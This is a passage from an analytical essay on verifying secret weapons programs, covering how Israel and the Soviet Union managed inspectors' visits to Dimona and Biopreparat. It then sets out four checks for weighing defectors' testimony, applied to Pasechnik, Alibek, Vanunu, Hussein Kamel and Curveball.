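The IAEA attributed later public allegations only to open sources, so they indicate how such tips fared in general rather than how any one group's tips fared.

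| Place | Public allegation | What the IAEA found in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Natanz | large underground nuclear facility | two enrichment plants under construction |
| Arak | heavy water plant | heavy water plant under construction |
| Kalaye Electric | possible enrichment | enriched particles; Iran admitted centrifuge tests |
| Lashkar Ab'ad | laser and centrifuge enrichment | no enrichment visible in August; Iran admitted a pilot laser enrichment plant in October |
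| Ramandeh | laser and centrifuge enrichment | mainly agricultural research |
| Kolahdouz | enrichment at an industrial complex | no visible sign of enrichment; inspectors took samples |

Lashkar Ab'ad shows the risk of relying on a visit alone. Iran had dismantled the laser equipment there in May, three months before the inspectors came, and they saw lasers but no enrichment.

The source of the group's information is unclear. Press accounts have pointed to Israeli intelligence, which is plausible but unproven. A government can use exiles to publish a secret without revealing how it learned it. The source matters little for the claims about Natanz and Arak, because inspectors could visit both sites. It matters more for the accusation about weapons, which a foreign intelligence service could have shaped for its own ends.

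The American confirmation came in December 2002, four months after the press conference. That was long enough to photograph a site the exiles had pointed out, so the confirmation does not show that Washington already knew about it. There is firmer evidence about what China knew, because it had supplied the uranium hexafluoride in 1991. The IAEA got China to confirm the shipment only after asking repeatedly.

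## Visiting a site its owners have prepared

Israel had almost four months to prepare Dimona for the first official American team, much as Iran had time to prepare Lashkar Ab'ad, and Israeli officials decided what the team would see. A visit like that can establish what was in certain rooms on a certain day. How much it can establish about the rest of the site depends on who picks the date and the rooms, which employees the visitors meet, and whether they may take samples and come back.

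### Negotiating a way into Dimona

President Kennedy asked for a visit within days of taking office in January 1961, and the State Department repeated the request about once a week. The Israeli ambassador replied that his government was occupied with a political crisis at home. Cohen and Burr, in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, think Ben-Gurion may have magnified or manufactured the crisis to gain time. He agreed to a visit in April, after two American go-betweens persuaded him that admitting scientists in return for a meeting with Kennedy could save the project.

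On 20 May 1961 two scientists chosen by the Atomic Energy Commission, Ulysses Staebler and Jesse Croach, toured the unfinished site. Its director, Manes Pratt, told them what Ben-Gurion had said, that it was a step toward nuclear power. They came home "satisfied that nothing was concealed from them". Their hosts had mentioned that the reactor's power might one day double. Doubling it from the declared 24 megawatts would have cut the time needed to make a bomb's worth of plutonium from about 11 months to less than six. The scientists thought it understandable to start with a cautious design. They told the State Department that the reactor would eventually make small amounts of plutonium suitable for weapons, but left this out of their official report.

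In September 1962 Staebler returned to Israel with Thomas Haycock to check the small reactor at Soreq. Israel had still not formally answered the request for a second visit to Dimona. Their host, the physicist Yuval Ne'eman, took them to the Dead Sea, and on the way back he suggested stopping at Dimona to say hello to the director, whom Staebler knew. The director was out, so engineers showed them the reactor for about 40 minutes. The two men weren't sure whether they were guests or inspectors, and they did not enter every building they saw, but they concluded that Dimona was a research reactor. The Israelis offered to let them finish the next morning, which would have delayed their journey home by four days. When American officials kept asking for a visit, Ne'eman answered that they had just had one. In the 1990s he told Avner Cohen that the detour was a trick he had planned.

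In 1963 Kennedy demanded visits to Dimona twice a year. Levi Eshkol, who became Israel's prime minister that June, agreed only to "periodic visits". The team that came in January 1964 spent about 11 hours at the site and believed it had inspected every significant facility, according to Cohen and Burr's *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (2021). It found no separation plant, and estimated that Israel would need two or three years to produce a nuclear device after deciding to do so. The Israelis showed the team the space where they would have put a pilot separation plant and said they had postponed the plant indefinitely. Four months earlier Eshkol had told senior cabinet colleagues how much he feared that visiting Americans would discover the separation plant, which was already under construction. The team's estimate of the time needed may have been reasonable,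 but the team was wrong to think that Israel had yet to decide.

Washington then used that estimate to decide how often it needed to visit. When Eshkol asked to put off the next visit until after the election of November 1965, American analysts calculated that a two-year gap would be long enough to build a separation plant and make 6 to 12 kilograms of plutonium, enough for up to two test devices. The State Department asked instead for a visit of at least two days with full access, operating records, independent measurements and the right to check where any plutonium had gone. Eshkol rejected these terms outright and said the Americans had to come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'". The State Department, which had always said "visit" to Israeli diplomats but "inspection" in its internal papers, did not object.

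The next team therefore got ten hours, on 30 January 1965. The Israelis ended the visit in the late afternoon, before the Americans had been inside all the buildings. They also called questions about buying uranium abroad "outside the scope of the visit". The team still agreed that it had a satisfactory basis for judging the site. The visit was on a Saturday, as were those in 1961 and 1967, so most of the ordinary staff would probably have been at home. That would have suited a host with something to hide, but it also kept the visits quiet, as Israel openly wanted.

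The table compares the American conclusions with the dates that Cohen and Burr now give for the hidden work.

| Visit | What the American team concluded | What Israel was doing |
|---|---|---|
| May 1961 | peaceful project, nothing concealed | building the reactor |
| September 1962 | research reactor | building the reactor |
| January 1964 | no separation plant | building the separation plant |
| January 1965 | no near-term possibility of a weapons program | finishing the separation plant |
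| 1966 | no evidence of weapons work, but a "bare possibility" that the reactor had made about 3 kg of plutonium | starting to make weapons-grade plutonium |
| April 1967 | no separation plant, existing or under construction | about a month from assembling its first nuclear devices |

The visits continued until 1969. Cohen and Burr count nine in one article and eight in another. The lower count includes seven visits after the 1963 agreement, which leaves only one before it, so it probably omits the 40-minute tour of 1962.

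### The visit of April 1967

The 1966 team took the possibility of deception seriously and recommended that American intelligence watch the whole country for a hidden separation plant. Burr and Cohen report that in February 1967 Israeli sources told the US embassy that Israel "either has or is about to complete" such a plant at Dimona. The sources also said that the reactor was running at full capacity to make material for weapons. The head of the State Department's intelligence bureau passed this on in March and wanted the next team to find out whether it was true. Nobody knows whether the team ever heard about these claims.

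Its *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) is unusually frank about how little the Americans could check. When they asked to take wipe samples, the physicist Amos de-Shalit consulted someone and refused, saying that the original agreement ruled out instruments, photographs and sampling. The Americans could not verify that no new uranium ore concentrate had arrived, because they had no time to open all the containers, but they believed the Israelis' statement that none had. They also asked about 100 tonnes of concentrate from Argentina, and de-Shalit and the new director said they had never heard of it.

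They also asked whether a French firm was designing a separation plant for Israel, and mentioned Saint-Gobain. Their hosts said no. The journalist Pierre Péan later reported that Saint-Gobain had supplied the plant. The Americans had therefore asked about the right company, but they could test the denial only by looking at more of the site.

The Americans reported that the reactor had run on only about a third of the days since the previous visit, which was consistent with research and contradicted the sources in Tel Aviv. They had no instruments of their own, so they must have taken that figure from records or gauges that the Israelis controlled. They were more careful about the fuel. They noted that the reactor and its storage pool held about 11 kilograms of plutonium and that Israel could probably build a separation plant in 12 to 18 months, so they wanted to watch the used fuel leave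 for France and to return at least once a year. According to Cohen and Burr, Israel never sent any used fuel back.

### The false control room

The best-known story about these visits is that Israel built a fake control room. It comes from *The Samson Option*, a 1991 book by the American journalist Seymour Hersh, who cited anonymous Israeli sources. In a passage quoted on the history website Bunk, Hersh describes false control panels and computer-driven instruments that appeared to show the output of a 24-megawatt reactor. According to Bunk, Israel also put up fake walls around the elevators leading down to the separation plant.

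Cohen and Burr find Hersh's account of a false control room credible enough to repeat, but they cite no declassified document that confirms it. There is better evidence for the concealment itself, including Eshkol's remark to his colleagues and the photographs and testimony that the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper in 1986. A false control room would explain how the 1967 team got its low operating figure, but so would a false logbook, which is much easier to produce. An analyst can conclude that the visits failed without relying on the control room story, and should not cite it as a proven technique.

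### Biopreparat in January 1991

Soviet officials also had time to prepare. After Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, British and American leaders pressed Gorbachev about Pasechnik's account, and in 1990 Gorbachev invited a joint team to visit Biopreparat sites. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits that followed, wrote in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the two sides first had to agree on the sites, the length of each visit, the recording rules, and the team's size and vaccinations. He thought these long negotiations gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up the institutes and write cover stories for them. Frank Malinoski, an American army medical researcher on the team, told Frontline about two weeks of stonewalling in London in December 1990 (*Frank Malinoski*).

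In January 1991 the team visited the four main research institutes in Russia, spending about two days at each. It did not visit the weapons plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

Malinoski remembered rooms stripped of all their equipment. One was a cold room two stories high and about 40 feet square, and the hosts gave only vague answers about what they had kept in it. The team met perhaps ten to thirty people at institutes that employed thousands. At Obolensk the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing airborne germs. They also resisted letting the visitors look closely at a chamber built for explosions. The visitors had little time to argue, because a long dispute at one institute could shorten their visit to the next.

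The hosts' explanations often raised more suspicion than silence would have. In Leningrad they said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. Elsewhere they said that aerosol tests helped them develop detectors to defend against an attack. A defensive program could have used both kinds of equipment, so the agricultural story was an unnecessary lie, and it made the defensive explanation harder to believe. At Koltsovo technical staff said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. By international agreement, only two laboratories, in Atlanta and Moscow, were supposed to hold the virus.

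Malinoski also treated the scale of the facilities as evidence. Obolensk had an eight-story building with three floors for plague work, and there were fermenters a story and a half high, while the United States ran its defensive research from two buildings at Fort Detrick. Scale is weaker evidence than the smallpox contradiction or the salt mill, because Soviet industry built a lot of things too big. The hosts said that large fermenters were simply how they did things.

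Malinoski said the major proof was the information the team had brought with it, from intelligence and from Pasechnik. Kelly agreed that the visits confirmed earlier assessments without producing a "smoking gun". Visitors expecting an antibiotics agency, as the 1961 team expected a research reactor, might have blamed the empty rooms on bad management. But visitors who arrive convinced of a weapons program may treat every locked door as evidence of guilt. In this case, Ken Alibek, who had escorted the team for Biopreparat, later provided an independent check by confirming that the Soviet side had deceived it.

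### How the inspections stalled

The Soviet side demanded visits in return, and in December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites. It saw derelict bunkers and filling lines from the abandoned American weapons program, and claimed that they were being kept for future use. Malinoski thought the demand was meant to put the Americans on the defensive. Kelly agreed that it drew attention away from Russia, but he also thought it kept the process going.

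In August 1992 the British foreign secretary and the American acting secretary of state wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that biological weapons work was continuing covertly despite Yeltsin's ban. Urban obtained the letter for *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993). A few weeks later the three governments signed the Trilateral Agreement, which promised visits to any non-military biological site at any time. That November a Russian commission of inquiry examined the Leningrad institute with British and American observers present. The observers asked the questions while the Russian members watched, and the commission concluded that nothing improper was going on. Urban visited the institute in December. Its director told him that the institute had never been directly involved in making biological weapons, although Russia's foreign ministry had already confirmed that it had. Another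 scientist whispered to Urban not to believe the director.

British and American teams visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994, as the British government confirmed in Hansard (1999). Three of them, at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, held evidence of large-scale work since 1975, including production areas hardened against attack and space for weapons-filling lines. At Berdsk and Omutninsk the teams also wanted to see neighbouring organizations, but the Russians defined each site by its legal boundaries and said that visiting the neighbours would count towards the quota of four.

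The drug company Pfizer objected so strongly to return visits by Russian inspectors to two of its sites that Vice President Al Gore had to intervene. Kelly counts the industry's reaction among the reasons the United States rejected a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

The three governments never agreed on access to Russia's military laboratories, which Kelly considered the core of the program. Their experts met twice in 1994, and Russia's account of its past work fell well short of what the others expected. The last step was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American secretary of state did not answer.

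### Terms that make a visit informative

| | Dimona, 1961–1967 | Biopreparat, January 1991 | Trilateral visits, 1993–1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | weeks or months | sites agreed in advance talks | 24 hours, in practice often a weekend |
| Choice of rooms | hosts' tour | hosts refused some requests | whole legal site, but not its neighbours |
| Samples | refused in 1967 | disputed | allowed within limits |
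| Staff | director and a few scientists | 10–30 out of thousands | hosts had to provide people authorized to discuss past work |
| Return visits | about yearly, renegotiated | one institute, three years later | two rounds, then none |

Short notice matters most for things that people can move, such as lasers, cultures and papers. It would have done little at Dimona, because nobody could have moved a six-story underground plant. The team there needed the right to choose which doors to open and to ask for building plans. Kelly doubted that short notice worked even in Russia, because the government institutes had clearly prepared for visitors. Only the private companies in the West were surprised.

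What a sample can reveal depends on when it is taken. A wipe taken at Dimona in 1961 could not have found plutonium, because Israel had not made any. By April 1967 the separation plant had been working for perhaps a year, and traces on shoes, door handles or waste tanks might have revealed it. Cohen and Burr think the ground rules that Eshkol refused would have given the Americans "a fighting chance". That seems fair for 1966 and 1967 but doubtful for the earlier visits.

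Talking to employees is useful because they can contradict each other, as they did at Koltsovo. Malinoski also noticed that his hosts boasted in the corridors about how much more they knew about plague, but not in the meetings with tape recorders running. Hosts can prevent such lapses by letting visitors meet only a few rehearsed people, so a visiting team learns more by asking to see a technician than by spending another hour with the director.

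Return visits let a team compare accounts. After the 1962 tour, officials in Washington noticed that the hosts had described the use of some equipment differently from the year before. But return visits can also help the host, by letting it show progress on its cover story. Two members of the 1967 team had been before, and were impressed that Israel had kept its promise to make Dimona more of a research center, with staff lecturing at the university in Beersheba and a training program for students.

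The visitors' own government can also undermine a visit by keeping the visitors apart from people who know what to look for. John Hadden, the CIA's station chief in Israel from 1964 to 1968, told Avner Cohen that his office understood what Dimona was doing, including the reprocessing, but was not allowed any contact with the visiting scientists. Hadden was an old man when he recalled this, so his account may be inaccurate.

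### "Nothing found"

Weeks after the 40-minute tour in 1962, American diplomats told President Nasser of Egypt that a recent visit had confirmed Israel's statements about the reactor. They told the British and Canadians much the same, and did not explain why the visit had been so brief. The CIA thought the tour had left basic intelligence questions unanswered, but American officials did not share that doubt with the three governments.

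The United States sent the inspectors to Dimona and was also the government most eager to cite their findings. President Johnson wanted to reassure Egypt's President Nasser that the project was peaceful, but Israeli Prime Minister Eshkol objected because he preferred to keep Nasser guessing, according to the National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* (2020). Before the 1965 visit, the State Department told the scientists that evidence of peaceful purposes could help calm Egypt. The scientists may have ignored this, but nobody had given them a comparable reason to report doubts.

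In 1991, Iran invited the IAEA to visit any location. The agency made four such visits over the next decade, agreeing with Iran in advance on the timing, sites and equipment. The inspectors did not carry satellite positioning devices, for fear of seeming distrustful, so they could not confirm that Iran had taken them to the places they had asked to see. Iran then presented the agency's "no findings" statements as clean bills of health, Chen Zak wrote in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities* (2002). Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors had also spent years visiting three or four buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear center. After the war, they found that Iraq had done most of its secret development work in an area of the site they had never entered.

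A negative report is harder to use this way if it lists the rooms the team did not enter, the samples it could not take and the statements it accepted on trust. The 1967 team wrote most of this down, below a unanimous conclusion that there was nothing to suspect.

The usual defense of imperfect visits is that they make concealment a burden. Cohen and Burr write that Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each American team. Israel also had to run a believable research center, and Eshkol worried about being caught. But it is much harder to show that this slowed the weapons work. In October 1961, American intelligence estimated that Israel could make enough plutonium for one or two crude weapons a year by 1965 or 1966 if it had a large enough separation plant, and Israel kept roughly to that schedule. Péan mentions some delays in finishing the plant, but the visits may not have caused them.

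The visits to Biopreparat seem to have done more good. Officials emptied rooms that scientists had presumably been using, and Kelly credits the process with encouraging Yeltsin's public admission in 1992 and with the destruction of some equipment at Obolensk. Berdsk and Omutninsk also changed some of their work, but Kelly could not say how much of this the inspections had caused, because by then the institutes were also running out of money.

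## Weighing what defectors and other insiders say

An insider can reveal the purpose of the work and the names of the people who order it, which investigators can rarely learn from a building, a purchase record or a wipe sample. When British and American scientists toured Biopreparat in January 1991, they already had a good idea of what the test chambers were for, largely because of Vladimir Pasechnik, who had left the organization just over a year earlier. He had run the Leningrad institute that built one of the chambers. He could say that his staff used it to learn which concentrations of a germ were most lethal, and that their orders came from Biopreparat's council.

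Insiders also misremember, repeat gossip and sometimes make things up. In 2002 the United States concluded that Iraq had biological weapons largely because of an Iraqi engineer whose story was false.

### Four checks

An official American inquiry examined that mistake and published its findings in 2005. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* describes what an intelligence service should find out about a human source. Its requirements amount to four checks:

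- **Access:** Did the person hold the job he claims, and could he have seen or heard what he describes?
- **Motive:** What does he gain if people believe him, and could a hostile service be controlling him?
- **Corroboration:** Does evidence that does not come from him agree with his account?
- **Consistency over time:** Does the account stay the same when someone asks again, or does it grow in ways that suit him?

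Analysts can judge whether a story is consistent and technically plausible without meeting the source. The officers who handle the source have to confirm who he is and where he worked. Both groups need to check each claim separately, because the director of an institute knows his own laboratories well but may know nothing of the general staff's plans. An engineer at a commercial AI developer would have similarly limited knowledge.

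### Two men from Biopreparat

Pasechnik defected to Britain in late October 1989 while abroad on business. In his first interview, with Urban in 1993, he said nobody had told him directly why the state had set up his institute. He said he had worked out its purpose from top-secret documents he received as director, and had learned only after defecting that the work violated a treaty. He said he defected out of "disgust" and to help stop the program.

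His claims about his own institute had the strongest basis. They covered the explosion chamber, the rooms for testing airborne germs, and a 1984 order from Biopreparat's council to begin intensive work on plague the next year. He also described work at Obolensk and Koltsovo, which he probably knew about through colleagues and the council. He inferred from how the Soviet system worked that many senior officials must have known the program's real purpose.

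Pasechnik had less direct experience of weapons production. His *Guardian* obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), puts Soviet capacity at 200 kilograms of plague agent a week by 1987. But Alibek and Handelman write that he took no personal part in production and that much of what he could say about it was hearsay, so the figure needs support from someone who worked in a factory.

Western governments were cautious about Pasechnik's information at first because they knew little about him, according to Wright. Published accounts of his life conflict even on where he was born. Wright says he was born in Stalingrad and both his parents died in the wartime fighting there, while Urban says he was born in Leningrad and his father died in the war with Finland. President Bush did not mention the program when he met Gorbachev at Malta that December, and the first formal protest came more than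 six months after the defection. Doubts about Pasechnik may explain some of the delay, but diplomacy probably explains more. A former Bush administration official later told Alibek that American and British leaders feared a public quarrel would weaken Gorbachev and endanger arms control.

The central claim held up when Russia, in a 1992 declaration to the United Nations, confirmed offensive research at several places, including Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. Pasechnik also told Urban that attempts to make plague resistant to antibiotics had not succeeded by the time he left. A source trying to impress his hosts would have had little reason to volunteer this.

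Ken Alibek had much wider access because he had worked at Biopreparat's headquarters, and he arrived in the United States in 1992 with more recent knowledge. American officials questioned him nearly every weekday for most of his first year. One defense analyst told him, "We're only interested in what you know, not what you think could happen." This was a sensible rule for questioning a source, though Alibek and Handelman present it as a failure of imagination. Its drawback was that few officials asked what the weapons could do, which Alibek knew.

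Alibek confirmed the core of Pasechnik's account. The two men had not seen each other since 1989, so they could not have agreed on a story in the West. But the officials questioning Alibek already knew Pasechnik's version and could have led him towards it. A better test came from Bill Patrick, who had supervised product development in the abandoned American weapons program. Patrick had worked on many of the same technical problems, so Alibek would have found it hard to bluff him.

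Not all of Alibek's claims have the same support.

| Claim in Alibek's memoir | How he could know | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat developed biological weapons | he helped to run it | Pasechnik's account; Russia's 1992 declaration |
| Western governments first protested in late 1989 | memory | a Soviet official's notes date the protest to 14 May 1990 |
| Soviet forces used the disease glanders in Afghanistan | a casual remark by a senior officer | unexplained reports of disease among the guerrillas |
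| Russian scientists were following a plan that included a smallpox–Ebola weapon | a project he had approved, and articles published after he left | a US Army specialist called the idea "sheer fantasy" |
| Iraq amassed hundreds of thousands of gallons of anthrax | no access | Iraq admitted to 30,165 liters of all agents, about 8,000 gallons |

Alibek's figure for Iraq is at least 25 times what Iraq admitted. UN inspectors never managed to verify Iraq's number, but Alibek had no special knowledge that would let him correct it. He conceded that he could not know whether anyone had made the combined virus. Disease is common among guerrillas in wartime, so the reports from Afghanistan do little to support the officer's remark.

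Alibek had a motive to describe the danger as continuing. By the time he published his memoir, he worked for a research and development company and gave lectures, and his knowledge of biological weapons was valuable. But American officials had warned him not to speak too bluntly about Russia, so at least on that subject he was not telling his hosts what they wanted to hear.

### How Moscow responded

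Vitaly Katayev, who worked on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, kept papers that show how Soviet officials discussed the problem among themselves. Hoffman published translations of several. The first dates from 19 December 1989, when officials expected questions about Pasechnik's revelations and still faced old ones about the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. It records a decision to keep blaming natural causes, while hinting that the military compound might have been involved.

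On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that would have told the West that the outbreak was under investigation. It also suggested exchanging some information about biological weapons with the United States. Five days later Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected, insisting that there had been no accident at the compound and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had such weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the proposal and called its language "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, including Katayev, then commented that Karpov had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons, a complaint that would make little sense if there had been nothing to disclose.

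On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest, saying they had information about a large secret program. Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, took detailed notes, which are better evidence of the date than Alibek's memory nine years later. On 15 May, at Gorbachev's request, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, wrote him a letter about the program. Hoffman calls the letter a very selective account and concludes that Soviet officials lied to each other, including to their president.

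Zaikov's letter may not have deceived Gorbachev much. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's earlier role unclear, but according to Alibek and Handelman, he signed a decree in 1988 ordering mobile production equipment that would keep the weapons work ahead of inspectors. If so, the letter gave him an official version of something he already partly knew. Zaikov had both access and a strong motive to slant his account, which is why confidential documents need the same checks as people's testimony.

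Secretary of State James Baker raised the matter with Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze on 17 May and handed him a short paper. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true, but would check. Bush discussed it with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. In late July officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft Shevardnadze's answer, and the talking points for 1 August included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze later alluded to the episode in his memoirs and wrote that lying is always unproductive.

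How much he had known is uncertain. Alibek and Handelman say that he was not among the few people with full knowledge of the program, and that he was furious to learn of it from foreigners. Hoffman's documents show him taking part in the concealment by mid-1990. Both accounts can be true if he learned the facts that spring. Karpov seems to have guessed already. When Alibek brought him a false reply to the Western protest, Karpov said he knew none of it was true, and signed it.

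### What ended the program

Pasechnik's defection ended the secret military work at his own institute. Biopreparat's managers decided to destroy everything there related to the work and make the institute civilian in fact as well as in name. One of them proposed killing Pasechnik, but a KGB colonel cut the discussion short.

Elsewhere, research and development of new weapons continued for two more years. Alibek and Handelman blame London and Washington for keeping the defection quiet, which meant Moscow did not have to answer to the public at home or abroad. A public accusation might have worked faster, but it might also have strengthened the officials who opposed any admission.

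The larger changes came from Soviet and Russian leaders. Alibek credits a decree by Gorbachev for the destruction of the assembly lines at several plants. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Yeltsin admitted the program's existence in April 1992 and ordered an end to it. His admission covered Russia as well as the Soviet Union, according to Tucker (1999). Foreign governments had used Pasechnik's information to press both leaders, and lack of money also slowed the institutes. Even after Yeltsin's decree, Russia's own diplomats couldn't find out whether Biopreparat was obeying it. Grigory Berdennikov, the deputy foreign minister, told Urban, "When we speak to those people they say 'no'. So what can we do?"

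In the same article Berdennikov called the research one of the old Soviet Union's best-guarded secrets. In November 1996 he told members of the Biological Weapons Convention that Russia had "never developed, produced, accumulated, or stored biological weapons". Read literally, the 1996 statement leaves out the Soviet Union, but it still contradicts Yeltsin's admission. Official denials should also stay consistent over time, and Russia's did not. In 1999 Tucker reported that several Defense Ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and that the US government thought some Russian facilities might be preserving a weapons capability.

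### Photographs and trunks

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked as a technician at Dimona for about nine years, gave the *Sunday Times* of London some 60 photographs he had taken inside. The newspaper had reason to be careful, because three years earlier it had announced the discovery of Hitler's diaries, which were forgeries. It showed the photographs to Theodore Taylor, a former American weapons designer, who judged that they were of a nuclear weapons program. Frank Barnaby, a British nuclear physicist, questioned Vanunu at length, repeating questions in different forms to see whether the answers changed.

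The experts could compare the equipment in Vanunu's photographs with what such work requires, and check whether his account of his job as a technician fitted the rooms he had photographed. The photographs could not show how much plutonium the plant produced each year. Vanunu said it separated about 40 kilograms. At one gram per megawatt-day, that takes 40,000 megawatt-days, or a reactor running at about 110 megawatts every day of the year. Israel had declared a power of 24 megawatts. Either the reactor was more than four times as powerful as Israel had said, or Vanunu's figure was too high, and analysts who accept the photographs still disagree about the amount.

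Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome before the newspaper published his account and took him to Israel, where a court later convicted him of treason and espionage. Israel's response suggests that he had revealed real secrets, though a government might also punish an employee for making up harmful claims. He learned what the plant did by working there, but he would not have learned from his job when Israel's leaders had decided to build weapons or how they meant to use them.

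The Iraqi general Hussein Kamel left for Jordan on 8 August 1995, five weeks after Iraq admitted making biological agents at Al Hakam. Iraq then withdrew its latest declaration, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. Its new account added weapons filled with biological agents. The WMD Commission puts the number at 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

The timing suggests that Kamel's departure mattered more than his testimony to the inspectors. On 20 August, Iraq led UNSCOM's inspectors to a farm, supposedly his family's, where the IAEA reported that they found more than a hundred metal trunks and boxes of documents covering every category of weapon. UNSCOM did not interview Kamel until the evening of 22 August, in Amman. Iraq seems to have acted on what it feared he would say, and blaming him for hiding the documents also gave it an excuse for its earlier declarations.

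Documents let the inspectors test Iraq's statements without relying on anyone's memory. UN (1995) reported that much of the new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations and some of UNSCOM's own assessments. According to the United Nations, in 1999 the inspectors divided all their work in Iraq into the periods before and after Kamel's departure.

Kamel also said that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War and kept only the engineering details. The public did not learn of this claim until *Newsweek* reported it in early 2003. A CIA spokesman called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", according to Democracy Now!. Rolf Ekeus, who had led the interview as UNSCOM's head, told the BBC that he had not believed Kamel. Iraq had never proved that it destroyed the weapons, and some growth medium was still missing.

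Kamel was right about the biological and chemical stocks, as far as the later search could establish. He had excellent access, because Saddam Hussein had ordered him to destroy the biological agents in 1991. A defector hoping for foreign support would also have gained more by saying that the weapons still existed. But Kamel had spent years deceiving inspectors, so it was reasonable for Ekeus to want proof. The American agencies were less even-handed. They gave weight to the new details about the nerve agent VX that came out after his defection, but in 2002 they still estimated that Iraq probably had at least 100 tonnes of chemical agents.

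### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq had germ-weapon plants on trucks and railway cars. According to the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *CURVEBALL Background* (2005), he claimed to be a project manager who had helped design them. The agency distributed almost 100 reports of what he said from January 2000 to September 2001. American intelligence had earlier judged that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in October 2002 it stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had them. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the mobile plants to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Prados writes in *The CURVEBALL Affair* that this part of the case rested on a single agent's knowledge.

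The American-led search after the invasion found no such plants. Former supervisors, relatives and travel records showed that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the project began. He had also been outside Iraq in 1998, when he claimed to have witnessed an accident that killed 12 workers. None of the supposed designers had heard of him.

The first check to fail was access to the source. German intelligence refused to let American officers question him, saying that he would not speak to Americans and, on several occasions, that he knew no English. When a Defense Department officer working with the CIA met him in May 2000, mainly to look for signs of exposure to a germ agent, his English was excellent and he appeared to have a hangover. The medical result was inconclusive. The WMD Commission found that the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that collected reports from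 human sources had not tried to validate him. It considered itself only a "conduit" and thought that analysts should judge whether a source was reliable.

Analysts at the CIA's center for weapons intelligence then treated the plausibility of Curveball's account as evidence that he had access to what he described. His descriptions were detailed and technically sound, and Iraq had a reason to move production out of the inspectors' reach. The Soviet Union had the same reason in 1988, if Alibek is right about Gorbachev's decree. All this made the story possible but added no evidence that it was true. The October estimate described Curveball as a defector whom the agencies "deemed credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible. Most readers would have assumed that someone had vetted him.

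The other three checks also gave warnings:

- On motive, an officer in the CIA's operations division noted that he had been more helpful when he needed resettlement.
- On consistency, the same officer said that his reports had improved markedly over time and declined after he received the equivalent of a US green card.
- On corroboration, three other sources had supplied one report each about mobile plants, against his hundred or so. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002, but it never recalled his report, which the estimate used anyway. Another took back his story in 2003.

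The best physical evidence available before the war contradicted Curveball. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used. Analysts suggested Iraq had put up a temporary structure to deceive the satellites. Similarly, a CIA memorandum treated UN inspectors' years of fruitless searching as a sign that the plants were well hidden. By that reasoning, no observation could have counted against his story. Another internal summary said American contractors had replicated his design and that it worked. Milton Leitenberg later found that nobody seemed to have built anything beyond drawings (Federation of American Scientists, 2006).

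It is less clear who should have stopped Powell from using the story. The CIA division chief responsible for relations with German intelligence said that a German representative had warned him over lunch in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that he had passed this on to senior officials. The CIA director and his deputy told the commission that they did not recall such warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. German officials later said that Curveball had never claimed to make germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so, according to the same newspaper's *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*. This doesn't fit his account of the accident during a production run. By then the officials had reputations to protect, but details may also have changed as the reports passed from one service to another.

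Investigators could not have interviewed his supervisors in Baghdad before the war, so a proper attempt to verify his access might have been inconclusive. The analysts could still have said that they could not verify it, and the commission thought they should not have based such a broad conclusion on one source whom the agencies had never been able to question properly. When the CIA obtained direct access to him in March 2004 and asked about the wall, he could not explain it, and the agency withdrew his reports.

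### With and without physical evidence

On its own, an insider's account can show inspectors which rooms to ask for and whom to interview. It can support a conclusion that a program exists if the source's position is confirmed and a second insider with separate access agrees, as Alibek did with Pasechnik. An account from a single unverified source cannot, however detailed it is. Quantities are usually the least reliable part of an account, unless the source kept the records, and an insider's knowledge of current activity ends when he leaves.

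Physical evidence and insider testimony can fill gaps in each other. The explosion chamber in Leningrad showed that the institute could test how germs behaved when a device burst, and Pasechnik could explain why his staff had wanted to know this. Vanunu's photographs supported his description of Dimona. Inspectors could confirm what the exile group had said about Natanz, but not its accusation about a bomb.

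Physical evidence used to check a source's claims has to be independent of the source. After the invasion, coalition forces found two trailers in Iraq, and Curveball said that components in photographs of them were similar to those he had described. The CIA announced that the trailers were probably mobile weapons plants, but investigators who examined them concluded that they almost certainly made hydrogen. The satellite images that seemed to support Curveball were also weak evidence, since they confirmed only the locations of certain buildings, which anyone who had visited them could have known.

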